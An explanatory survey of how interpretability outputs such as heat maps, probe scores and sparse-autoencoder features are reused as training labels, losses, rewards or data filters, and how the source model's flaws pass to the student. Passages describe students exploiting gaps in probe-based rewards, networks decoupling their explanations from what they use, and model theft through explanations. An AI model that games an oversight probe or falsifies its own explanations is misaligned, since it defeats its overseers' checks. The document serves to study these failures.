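# Risks of reusing interpretability outputs as training signals for other systems

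## How explanations of one model become training data for another

Interpretability research tries to establish what a trained machine-learning model responds to and how it arrives at an output. Its methods produce heat maps over images, scores for internal features, and readings of whether a concept is present in a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). Researchers built most of these tools so that people could inspect a model, but they now also use the outputs in training, as labels, loss targets, rewards or data filters. This saves human labor, since a heat map takes one or two passes through a network and replaces an outline that a person would have to draw by hand. The risk is that the second model learns flaws in the first model, or in the method used to interpret it, as if they were facts.

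A classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag illustrates the risk. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object to recognise. One was a deep neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses the local texture of an image into one long vector and applies a linear rule. On horses, the deep network scored 81.60% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45% in average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. But the deep network's heat maps highlighted the animal, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted almost entirely a small copyright tag in the bottom-left corner.

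Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse when they edited the tag out of a picture, and it labelled a picture of a sports car in a meadow "horse" when they added the tag. The benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the benchmark's organisers and participants overlooked the tags for many years.

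The heat map correctly showed that the classifier used the tag. If someone needs outlines of horses but has only photographs labeled "horse", they might use the hottest region of each map as the outline. On the tagged photographs, that outline would enclose a line of text. The map would mislabel where the horse is even though it correctly explains the classifier, and a more precise heat-map method would only trace the tag more accurately.

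Relying on the tag is a shortcut, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines as a model's reliance on a correlation between the answer and features irrelevant to the intended task. Some of these correlations exist in the world, and some arise only from how people collected the data. The Fisher vector classifier relied on both kinds, since it also recognised boats by the water under them, a correlation that exists in the world. The difference matters for reuse because a reviewer would probably reject a box around a caption on sight, but might well accept a box around a hull and much of the sea around it.

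### How the methods read a model

An attribution method gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to show how much that part influenced the output. A heat map is a picture of the scores. The oldest of the common recipes is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took a network's score $S_c$ for class $c$ on image $I$ and computed, for each pixel,

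$$M_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}}\right|$$

For colour images, the value for each pixel is the largest across the channels. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. This sensitivity is slightly different from how much the pixel contributes to the current score.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, and each grid $f_k(x,y)$ records where in the image one visual pattern occurs. In the networks that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied, the final step sums each grid into a single number and adds these numbers up with a weight $w_k^c$ for each class. CAM applies the same weights before the grids collapse:

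$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y)$$

Summed over all positions, the map equals the class score, so it is an exact account of which grid cells the score came from. The price is that the network has to end in this particular way. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed that condition by computing the weights from gradients. With $A^k$ for the feature maps, $y^c$ for the class score and $Z$ for the number of grid cells,

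$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Grad-CAM runs on almost any convolutional network. But $\alpha_k^c$ is an average over the whole grid, so one number has to stand for every position in a feature map, including positions that the later layers treat quite differently.

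The horse maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the output score and hands it back one layer at a time, with each neuron dividing its share among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. In the pure form nothing appears or disappears on the way, and the pixel scores add up to the prediction. (For the Fisher vector maps Bach and colleagues used a stabilised version that breaks this rule a little, because it gave better maps.)

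Language models require other tools, most commonly the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept, such as "this claim is false", from a model's activations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a probe predicts well across contexts, the activations contain information about the concept, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene by changing the internal representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes too.

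### Four routes from explanation to training signal

The source model is the model being explained, and the student is the model that trains on the explanation. The two may be the same network at different times.

The simplest form of reuse turns an explanation into a pseudo-label, a label that comes from a model but is treated in training as if a person had supplied it. Simonyan and colleagues came close to this in 2013. They cut object masks out of their gradient maps, drew boxes around the masks, and entered the boxes in a localization contest. They also planned to build such maps into "learning formulations". Selvaraju and colleagues later used Grad-CAM maps to supervise a segmentation network, which learns to assign pixels to objects. Many localization pipelines now work this way.

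An explanation can also enter the loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024) formulates the loss for explanation distillation as a distance between two heat maps of the same image, $\mathcal{L} = d(g^T, g^S)$, one from the source model (the "teacher", $T$) and one from the student ($S$). The loss is zero when the maps match. The paper's argument depends on the assumption that the teacher has little or no shortcut learning, because a spurious cue that did not affect the teacher will then not affect a student with matching maps. By the same reasoning, a teacher that relies on the tag would supply maps that reward the student for relying on it. A related method, GALS, converts Grad-CAM maps of the vision-language model CLIP into masks and then applies a right-for-the-right-reasons loss, which penalises a second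 network for sensitivity to anything outside the mask.

Prasad and colleagues used probe readings as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs and training strengthens the ones that score well. They trained a language model to retract or correct its own false claims. A larger model with web search graded sample corrections, and probes trained to predict those grades then scored the language model's attempts at a fraction of the cost. Errors can therefore enter the reward through the larger model's grades or through the probes' predictions of them.

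Filtering is the least visible route, because the explanations only affect which data is kept out of the student's training. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) set out to train language models without medical knowledge, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. They needed to label individual tokens (words and word fragments) as medical or non-medical. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable theme. One language model described each feature, another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical, and 600 medical features remained after a quality check. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features fired strongly on it, or if it was next to a medical token and at least one of them fired on it at all. The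 researchers then trained a small classifier on these labels and used its predictions to determine which tokens the new models could train on.

Rathi and Radford say the labels are "noisy in systematic ways". The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894 on held-out web text (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), but that score measures agreement with labels made the same way, so it could not reveal errors that all the labels share. Exam questions give better evidence that the filtering worked despite any errors the features introduced. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions and did no noticeably worse on subjects far from medicine. They did slightly worse in biology, where one would expect mislabelled tokens to cause harm.

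The routes also differ in whether the student can influence the reading. A box saved on disk stays fixed while the student trains, but training can directly alter the student's own heat map once that map is part of the loss. Bassi and colleagues cite work in which networks trained with this kind of loss learned to break the link between positions in a Grad-CAM map and positions in the image, so an improved map may not show which parts of the image the network uses. Prasad and colleagues guard against a similar problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model.

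Reusing explanations is not harmful in itself. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes a way to find artefacts like the horse tag by analysing heat maps across a dataset, and then to suppress them by changing the training or adding layers to the finished network. Problems arise when a pipeline treats an explanation as the correct answer, rather than as evidence of a fault, as this method does.

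### A faithful map of a flawed model, an unfaithful map of a sound one

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a distinction that helps separate the possible errors. It calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. Neither implies the other. The tag map is faithful but implausible to anyone who expects a horse. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from it on some inputs, and it is more useful to ask how often and where this happens.

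The map in the horse tag case correctly shows a fault in the model, but a map can also be wrong about what the model uses. To test for this, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network with a known blind spot in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. They took a standard image classifier and permanently zeroed the weights connecting the lower 9 of the 14 rows in its last feature maps to the later layers. Because neighbouring rows cover overlapping parts of the image, this leaves a "dead zone" 54 pixels high, 24% of the image, that cannot affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy (the right class was among its five best guesses). Grad-CAM nevertheless put positive scores in the dead zone.

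Grad-CAM can highlight parts of an image that the model doesn't use because it multiplies each feature map by a single weight, the map's average gradient. Suppose a feature map responds to fur in both the upper and lower parts of a picture, but the later layers use only the upper part. If the average gradient is positive, Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by that number, and the lower fur is highlighted too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, for a simplified network with random weights and more than 20 filters, the expected score is positive wherever the image contains any activity. Most other CAM methods also use a single weight per map, and the exception they name is HiResCAM.

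Each of their test images also held two objects of the same class, one in the dead zone and one above it. Where the stray heat happens to fall on the animal in the dead zone, the map is false as an explanation but still a good label for where the animals are. A faithful map of a competent classifier can also outline an object poorly. Simonyan and colleagues warned that a saliency map may capture only the most discriminative part of an object, and the maps that Zhou and colleagues show for hens highlight the head. A pipeline designed to produce good boxes therefore has no particular reason to prefer the more faithful map.

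One can tell these faults apart by editing the hot region and running the model again. If the score collapses, as it did without the tag, the model relied on that region. If nothing happens, the method is at fault. Bach and colleagues ran a systematic version of this test, replacing regions with noise, starting with the highest-scoring, and checking that the prediction fell faster than under a random order. Comparing heatmaps with human-drawn boxes is not enough to identify the fault. Bach and colleagues define an outside-inside ratio for this comparison, the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's box divided by the average inside it, but a high ratio is equally consistent with a model that relies on context and a method that puts heat in the wrong place.

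People usually vet pseudo-labels by looking at them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement measures plausibility, as does comparison with human-made gold labels. Plausibility is the right test for deciding whether a box encloses a horse, but it doesn't show whether the source model is sound. If reviewers discard only the implausible maps, the student model may be trained on labels that look good but no longer include the best evidence of the source model's shortcut.

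### Propagation, amplification and laundering

*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) uses the term "inherited bias" for cases where one model feeds another and the second takes on the first one's tendencies. Propagation is the more specific case where the student makes the source model's error because it trained on the source's explanations. This cause is hard to establish, since a student that sees the same tagged photographs may learn to rely on the tag without those explanations. The student therefore has to be compared with a control student that has the same design and images but trained on human outlines or on maps from a source without the flaw.

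Let $r$ be the share of tagged horse photographs on which a model's answer flips when someone removes the tag. Then

- propagation would show as $r_{\text{student}} > r_{\text{control}}$;
- amplification, where the error grows on the way, would show as $r_{\text{student}} > r_{\text{source}}$ as well.

A student can inherit a flaw in weakened form, with $r$ between the control and the source, so a student that "does better than its teacher" may still have inherited the flaw. Amplification does occur in neighbouring areas. The survey describes image generators that never produced a certain artefact in one class because it was more common in the other, even though it occurred naturally in both. Classifiers trained on the generated images were less robust than classifiers trained without any added data.

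Laundering is the passing of a model's error into a later system in a form that looks like independent or human-made evidence. Showing it requires evidence that the error propagated and that a check which exposes it at the source misses it downstream. A single heat map centred on a copyright tag can expose the error, but once such maps are converted to box coordinates and stored as "annotations", the error is hidden unless someone draws the boxes back over the photographs. A student model tested against boxes from the same maps will score well where it repeats the mistake. With boxes, the information is still recoverable, though the record of where they came from is lost. Rewards and filters leave less to inspect, because a reward reaches the student as a single number and a filter only removes examples. Human-made data can contain the same kind of error. The tag entered PASCAL VOC through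 ordinary collection and survived years of use without any heat maps being involved, so a fair test for laundering compares detection rates with that baseline rather than with perfect detection.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical results can establish when errors in labels average out and when they pass to the student unchanged, but not how often real heat maps meet those conditions. Researchers can measure real error rates in localization pipelines by comparing the boxes with human-drawn ones, though they cannot tell from a misplaced box whether the model or the explanation method caused the error.

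Experiments with a planted shortcut establish causation because the experimenter adds the tag, knows which images carry it, and can remove it. Their weakness is that a coloured patch that perfectly predicts the class is easier to learn and to find than most shortcuts in real data. Teacher-student experiments hold the student fixed and vary the source of the explanations, which comes closest to measuring $r_{\text{student}}$ against $r_{\text{control}}$. However, many of them aim to show that a good teacher helps, and studies that never test a bad teacher provide little evidence about inherited flaws.

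Audits of existing models, by contrast, find real and sometimes serious flaws, but the auditor seldom has a control model or a full record of the training. An audit can therefore show that a model uses a shortcut, but usually not that the model learned it from heat maps used as training data. In reward experiments, unlike those with fixed labels, the student's outputs adapt to the score over thousands of updates, so the student can exploit any gap between the probe and the concept it is meant to measure. The wider dispute over whether developers should train on the tools they use for oversight draws on all of this evidence and on forecasts about more capable systems, which no present experiment can test directly.

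## What theory predicts about inherited errors

Theory can show which label errors a student averages away and which it keeps, but only for a student much simpler than any real network. An example with 1,000 pixels illustrates most of the argument.

### A thousand pixels

Suppose that, out of every 1,000 pixels in a set of photographs, 300 show a train, 100 show rails and 600 show something else. The task is to mark the train pixels. A source model's heat maps supply the labels, and they are likely to include rails by mistake because trains seldom appear without them. Masks are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels included in both the mask and the ground truth, divided by the number included in at least one of them.

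The ideal student here is trained on as many photographs as it needs. It can distinguish the three kinds of pixel, but not one rail pixel from another. It minimizes disagreement with the training labels by assigning each kind of pixel the most common training label for that kind.

If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, 270 of the 300 train pixels keep the right label and 70 of the other 700 gain a wrong one, so the labels have an IoU of 270/370, or 0.73. Most labels are still right for every kind of pixel, so the student learns the correct labelling and matches only the 90% of its training labels that are right. If the 100 errors are instead all the rail pixels, labelled as train, the student reproduces them, matches its training labels perfectly, and has an IoU of 300/400, or 0.75.

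| Wrong labels | IoU of the labels | Student's agreement with the labels | IoU of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all pixels, at random | 0.73 | 90% | 1.00 |
| all 100 rail pixels | 0.75 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 70 of the 100 rail pixels | 0.81 | 97% | 0.75 |
| 40 of the 100 rail pixels | 0.88 | 96% | 1.00 |

If 70 of 100 rail pixels are mislabelled, the student makes more errors than its labels contain. A student that makes hard decisions has to treat all rails alike, so it follows the majority and mislabels all 100. A student that reports probabilities would give the wrong label a probability of 0.7, which preserves some uncertainty, but applying a threshold of 0.5 removes it.

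The table also shows the problem with validating on pseudo-labels, since both flawed students agree with their labels more closely than either perfect student does. Random flips do little damage. No student can expect to beat 90% on fresh labels, and the perfect student scores 90%, so the pseudo-labels still rank students correctly. The rail error reverses the ranking, because a student that had somehow learned the truth would score 90% while the copying student would score 100%. A small hand-labelled sample is enough to catch an error this common. Thirty pixels, drawn at random from different photographs, would include at least one rail pixel about 96% of the time ($1-0.9^{30}$). For an error on 1% of pixels, a similar chance of detection would require about 300 pixels.

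### What decides whether an error averages out

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, put the majority vote into a general form. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the true label of input $x$ is "train", and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the probability that the label in the training data is "train". For two classes, they define the relative signal strength as

$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x)-\tfrac12}{\eta(x)-\tfrac12},\ 0\right\}$$

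Random 10% flips give every pixel a strength of 0.8. Rails with 40 wrong labels in 100 get a strength of 0.2, which is weak but enough. Rails with 70 wrong labels in 100 get a strength of zero, since the fraction's numerator is positive and its denominator is negative.

More data helps only where the signal strength is positive. If a share $\epsilon$ of inputs has no signal and there are $K$ classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that no learning rule can guarantee an excess error below $(1-1/K)\,\epsilon$, even with unlimited examples. Ordinary training that ignores the label errors guarantees an excess error of at most $\epsilon$, plus a term that shrinks with the amount of data. For the rails, these bounds are 5% and 10% of pixels once that term is negligible. A learner achieves the lower figure by guessing if it knows that the rail labels are unreliable but not in which direction. Where the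 signal is positive but weak, training needs more data. A strength of 0.2 makes the shrinking term five times as large, and offsetting that takes 25 times as many examples.

Label errors can depend on the input and still be harmless. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that when the chance of a flip depends on the input but not on its class, a method that converges to the best classifier on the noisy labels also converges to the best one on the clean labels. Errors are dangerous when the wrong label is the most common one among inputs that the student treats alike. It is impossible to tell from the noisy labels where this happens. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, conclude that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data. For image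 masks, *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) rejects the assumption that label errors are independent across pixels, and its correction method needs a clean validation set to estimate the bias.

In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) tested both kinds of error by training four segmentation models on brain scans whose tumour outlines they had deformed. They scored the models by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by their combined size. Random warps, which average out to the original outline, lowered the score by only 4% to 6% even when they were unrealistically large. Shifting every outline by the same five pixels lowered it by about 10%. A constant shift of 30 pixels lowered it by about 53% for three of the models and by 27% for the fourth, which also learned to turn diseased scans into healthy ones.

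One of Vorontsov and Kadoury's results fits the theory less well. When they cut away the left half of every tumour outline, a student that copied its labels would have marked half of each tumour and scored 0.67, but the networks lost only 5% to 8%. This is probably because the two halves of a tumour look much alike, so a network that relies on local appearance cannot easily learn to leave one half out. Vorontsov and Kadoury also redrew the random warps every time a network saw a scan, which helps the errors cancel. Labels saved once from a heat map stay fixed, so their errors cannot cancel in this way.

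That difference matters because a trained network and a fixed heat-map method normally give the same map for the same image. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, make this point about all labels that come from a model. No outside process corrupts the labels, and each input gets either the right one or the wrong one. Given enough data, a student that could distinguish every input would therefore copy every error, including those that look random to a person. If the 70 mislabelled rail pixels are the ones nearest the wheels, a student that can detect the distance to the wheels will mark those 70 and not the other 30.

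### How a student copies a linear model

A linear model shows the copying at its most complete. Let the teacher compute $f_T(x) = w_*^\top x + b_*$ from an input with $d$ features, and let the student compute $f_S(x) = w^\top x + b$. If their outputs match on the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then for every $i$

$$(w - w_*)^\top x_i + (b - b_*) = 0$$

This is a set of linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns, the differences between the two models' weights and biases. If no single hyperplane contains all the inputs, the only solution is that every difference is zero, so the student has recovered the teacher's weights and bias, including any weight on a copyright tag. Matching probabilities works just as well if the model converts its score to a probability with an invertible function. Yes-or-no labels reveal much less, only which side of the boundary each input falls on.

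Equations show what the student must learn if it matches, but not what training finds when there are too few inputs. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, worked this out for a linear student without a bias that starts from zero weights and learns from the teacher's probabilities by gradient descent in very small steps. With at least $d$ random inputs it recovers $w_*$ exactly. With fewer, it learns the projection of $w_*$ onto the span of the data, meaning the part of the teacher's weights that lies in directions in which the inputs vary. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to a student that starts from any weights $w_0$:

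$$\hat w = w_0 + P_X\,(w_* - w_0)$$

Here $P_X$ is the projection onto the span of the data. The student's weights come to match the teacher's only in directions that the data covers, and keep their starting values in all others.

In a simple example, a horse detector has two features, the amount of horse in the picture and the strength of the tag. The teacher's weights are $(1, 3)$, so it relies mostly on the tag, and the student's weights start at zero. If the student sees horses and tags vary separately, it learns $(1, 3)$. If it sees only untagged photographs, it learns $(1, 0)$, which removes the flaw. If horse and tag always appear together in equal amounts, it learns $(2, 2)$, which matches the teacher on every training photograph but relies less on the tag. A student can therefore inherit a weaker form of the teacher's flaw, and only a picture of a tag without a horse, or a horse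 without a tag, would reveal the difference.

Gradients remove this protection. The gradient of the teacher's output with respect to its input is

$$\nabla_x f_T(x) = w_*$$

whatever the input. A student that matches it at a single photograph has copied all the weights. Only the bias remains free, since a constant disappears when one takes the gradient, and one matched output fixes that too. The photograph need not contain a tag. An untagged picture still yields the gradient $(1, 3)$, because the gradient measures how much the score would change if a tag appeared. Removing tagged photographs from the training set therefore protects a linear student that learns from outputs, but does nothing for one that learns from gradients.

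Most heat maps carry less information than this. The map of Simonyan and colleagues takes absolute values, so the student has to learn from another source whether a feature counts for or against the class. Methods that score contributions, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, give each feature of a linear model the score $w_i x_i$. An absent tag then scores zero whatever its weight, so matching that score does not constrain the student's weight on the tag. The choice of attribution method thus affects whether a student can pick up a shortcut from clean pictures.

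Some of the result survives beyond linear models. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied networks with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i^\top x,\, 0)$$

Each unit is on for some inputs and off for others, so the units' boundaries divide the input space into cells, and the network is linear within each cell. When a path crosses one boundary, the gradient changes by exactly $w_iA_i$ or its negative, which gives the weights of the unit that switched, up to sign. The algorithm draws a random line through the space, finds the crossings by binary search, recovers one unit at each, and then solves a set of linear equations to determine the signs. If the rows $A_i$ are linearly independent, it recovers a network with the same output everywhere, with high probability, from about $h\log h$ queries. An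 algorithm that queried only outputs would need at least on the order of $dh$ queries, which is far more when the input is large.

A company that publishes explanations of its model's outputs may let attackers copy the model. Research on these attacks is also evidence of how much an explanation can transmit, including errors, since a perfect copy of a flawed model has the same flaws. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 attacks that exploit explanations, 13 of which aim to copy a model. They cite a result from Milli and colleagues in which a copy of a handwritten-digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with ten gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Oksuz and colleagues warn that many of these studies change the optimiser or the query strategy along with the explanation, so the explanation does not account for all of the gains. Attackers also choose their inputs,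 whereas a student model in an ordinary pipeline learns from whatever images are in the training set.

### Why matching heat maps need not copy behaviour

Most image classifiers have several outputs, and this opens a gap between the map and the decision. The network computes a score $f_i(x)$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

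Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. This multiplies each exponential in the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. But the gradient of each logit becomes $\nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be anything. For example, if the logits are 2 for "horse" and 0 for "cat", the probability of "horse" is 0.88. If $g$ is four times the brightness of the bottom-left corner and that corner is fully lit, the logits become 6 and 4. The probability is still 0.88, but the gradient map for "horse" now has a bright spot on a corner that has no effect on the decision.

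The construction also works in reverse, which matters more for a student that trains on maps. For any classifier $h$, however different from the source model $f$, adding $g = f_i - h_i$ to all of its logits makes the logit for class $i$ equal to $f_i$. The modified classifier then has the same gradient map as $f$ for that class on every possible image, but still makes the same predictions as $h$. A student could therefore reproduce every "horse" map of a sound teacher and still use the tag, or reproduce the maps of a tag-reliant teacher and ignore the tag.

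This is consistent with the linear result, where the model's single score was its behaviour, so adding $g$ would have changed it. With softmax, only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, and a map of one logit does not fix any difference. Matching the gradients of all the logits everywhere would solve this, apart from a constant for each class, and so would mapping the difference between two logits. But training pipelines commonly match one map per image on a finite set of images. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) does report distillation experiments in which students' maps drift towards the teacher's, right or wrong, even when the students match only its outputs.

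The argument proves that such networks exist but doesn't show that training produces them. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) deliberately altered a network so that the Grad-CAM maps computed from its logits were wrong for a football, while its softmax outputs and the maps computed from them stayed the same. Srinivas and Fleuret find it puzzling that ordinary networks have such orderly gradients, since the classification task doesn't require them. They suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. Gradient maps improved when they trained networks to bring this implicit model closer to the real images, and got worse when they trained networks to push it away. If they are right, a gradient map may trace what horses look like better than what the network uses to recognise them.

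Srinivas and Fleuret's result also affects how to test a map by editing the image. A change in the logit may come entirely from $g$, so they recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

### When students correct their labels

In practice students often do better than the labels they train on, and two lines of theory explain how. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, study a student that fits pseudo-labels and at the same time learns to give the same answer to slightly altered versions of an input. Two inputs are neighbours if small alterations can make them coincide. The theorem needs wrong labels on fewer than a third of the examples in every class. It also needs expansion, which means that any small group of examples within a class has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size. And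 examples of different classes should rarely be neighbours. If $\bar a$ is the largest share of wrong labels in any class, $\bar c$ the expansion factor, $c$ the smaller of $1/\bar a$ and $\bar c$, and $\mu$ a bound on how often the classes touch, then

$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{student}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{labels}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

With 10% wrong labels, $c = 6$ and well-separated classes, the student's error is at most 4%. At $c = 3$ the first fraction equals 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

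The proof counts the training labels that the student contradicts. Suppose the student copies the wrong label on a group of examples. Because it answers consistently, it must also mislabel their neighbours, and expansion ensures that the correctly labelled neighbours outnumber the group. The student would then contradict more of its training labels by copying the error than by correcting it. So a consistent student that fits its training labels as closely as it can will correct most of the errors in them.

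The rails show how this fails. Suppose each pixel with its surroundings is one example, and all rail pixels are neighbours of one another and of nothing else. The error rate is low enough, at 100 wrong labels among 700 non-train pixels, or 14%. But if all 100 rail pixels have the wrong label, their neighbourhood is just the rails themselves, and the expansion factor is 1. If 70 are wrong, the factor is 100/70, or 1.4. If 40 are wrong, it is 2.5, and the majority vote would succeed, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The factor exceeds 3 only when fewer than 34 are wrong. An audit that reported "86% of background labels correct" would miss this problem.

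Lang and colleagues cover a related case, in which a strong pretrained student learns from a weak teacher, and they rely on the student's inability to fit the teacher's mistakes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong labels in a class, and let $e$ measure how far the correctly labelled examples reach into the wrongly labelled ones: a sufficiently large group that makes up half of the former must have neighbours among at least $e/2$ of the latter. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and that fits the labels closely enough, their bound reduces to

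$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{student, truth}) \le \mathrm{Err}(\text{student, labels}) + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}e\right)$$

Without expansion ($e = 0$), this reduces to the trivial statement that the two kinds of disagreement add up. When $e$ is above $2/3$, the last term is negative, and the student can be more accurate than its labels. For the fully mislabelled rails, $e$ is zero because no correctly labelled pixel has a rail as a neighbour.

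They tested the idea on film reviews, with a deliberately crude teacher that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. A student that only weighs individual words can reproduce this rule exactly, and then corrects none of the teacher's errors. A linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a network that represents the meaning of sentences, cannot fit the rule as closely. On negative reviews, the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and this second student at most 4% over five runs. On positive reviews, the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student up to 35%. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, so it predicted which class would improve. An average over both classes would have hidden the difference in error correction between them.

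Spurious correlations in the training data can also affect how much a student improves on its teacher. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers data in which most examples follow a correlation, such as waterbirds on water, and a minority breaks it. The teacher learns from true labels, and the student learns from the teacher's labels (pseudo-labels) on data that may have a different minority share. When the shares are equal, the student always beats the teacher given enough pseudo-labels. As the shares move apart, the gain shrinks and can become a loss, even with unlimited pseudo-labels. Experiments on four image datasets followed the same pattern. When the teacher had learned from heavily skewed data, giving the student more balanced images reduced its gain. A team that collects more balanced images for the student but keeps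 the old teacher may therefore gain less than it expects.

Liu and colleagues raised accuracy in 67 of the 70 combinations they tested by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss that penalises disagreement with a label less heavily. This would not help with the rails, because a student that has only seen rails with the wrong label is as confident about them as about trains. Their theory also assumes that teacher and student could both represent the truth and that the teacher errs only because it learned from limited, noisy data, so it does not cover a heat-map method that always highlights the wrong thing.

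### Whether attribution errors meet the conditions

Some attribution errors meet these conditions. Ragged outlines, stray specks and the occasional map that misses its object resemble the random warps, and a student that finds the pattern hard to fit will smooth them out. Other errors meet none of them. Context such as rails, or the water under a boat, forms a separate visual category, so the neighbours of a wrong label are mostly wrong too, and the student can recognise the category as easily as the source did. Maps that cover only the most distinctive part of an object also exceed the limit on the error rate. If a map marks only the 60-pixel head of a 300-pixel animal, 80% of the animal's labels are wrong, and the majority vote removes the body. Coarse maps that spill over an object's edge conflict with the separation condition, since patches on either side of an edge can look almost the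 same.

In the theory of Liu and colleagues, the gain also grows as the student and the source represent the spurious cue less similarly. A network that trains on its own heat maps has the least to gain by this route, because errors in those maps tend to match what it already responds to. Longer training can undo corrections too. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Adaptive Early-Learning Correction for Segmentation from Noisy Annotations* that segmentation networks learning from such maps at first correct many wrongly labelled pixels but later memorise the errors.

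A single fault can produce errors of both kinds. Suppose a fifth of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag, and the source model outlines the horse well in untagged photographs but marks the tag instead of the horse in tagged ones. Four out of five horses are then labeled correctly, so the ideal student learns to find the horse in every photograph, which its source could not do. The tags are labeled wrongly every time, so the student also learns to mark them as part of the horse.

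## What measurements on object localization show

Localization benchmarks include outlines of objects drawn by people, so researchers can measure the errors in heat-map labels and compare a network trained on those labels with one trained on the outlines.

### From an image label to a mask

The usual task is weakly supervised semantic segmentation. "Weakly supervised" means that people supplied something cheaper than outlines, often just a list of the objects in each photograph. Most pipelines follow the same steps:

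1. A classifier learns to predict the image labels.
2. A class activation map (CAM) shows where the evidence for each listed object lies.
3. A refinement step sharpens the maps. A conditional random field (CRF), for example, encourages neighbouring pixels of similar colour to take the same label, while AffinityNet learns which pixels belong together and spreads scores between them.
4. Each pixel takes the class with the highest score, which gives a pseudo-mask.
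5. A segmentation network trains on the pseudo-masks as if people had drawn them.

Most of the results come from PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the benchmark with the horse tags. Researchers normally use 10,582 of its photographs for training and 1,449 for validation. MS COCO 2014 is larger, with 80 kinds of object and 82,081 training photographs. The standard score on both is mean IoU (mIoU), the IoU averaged over the classes.

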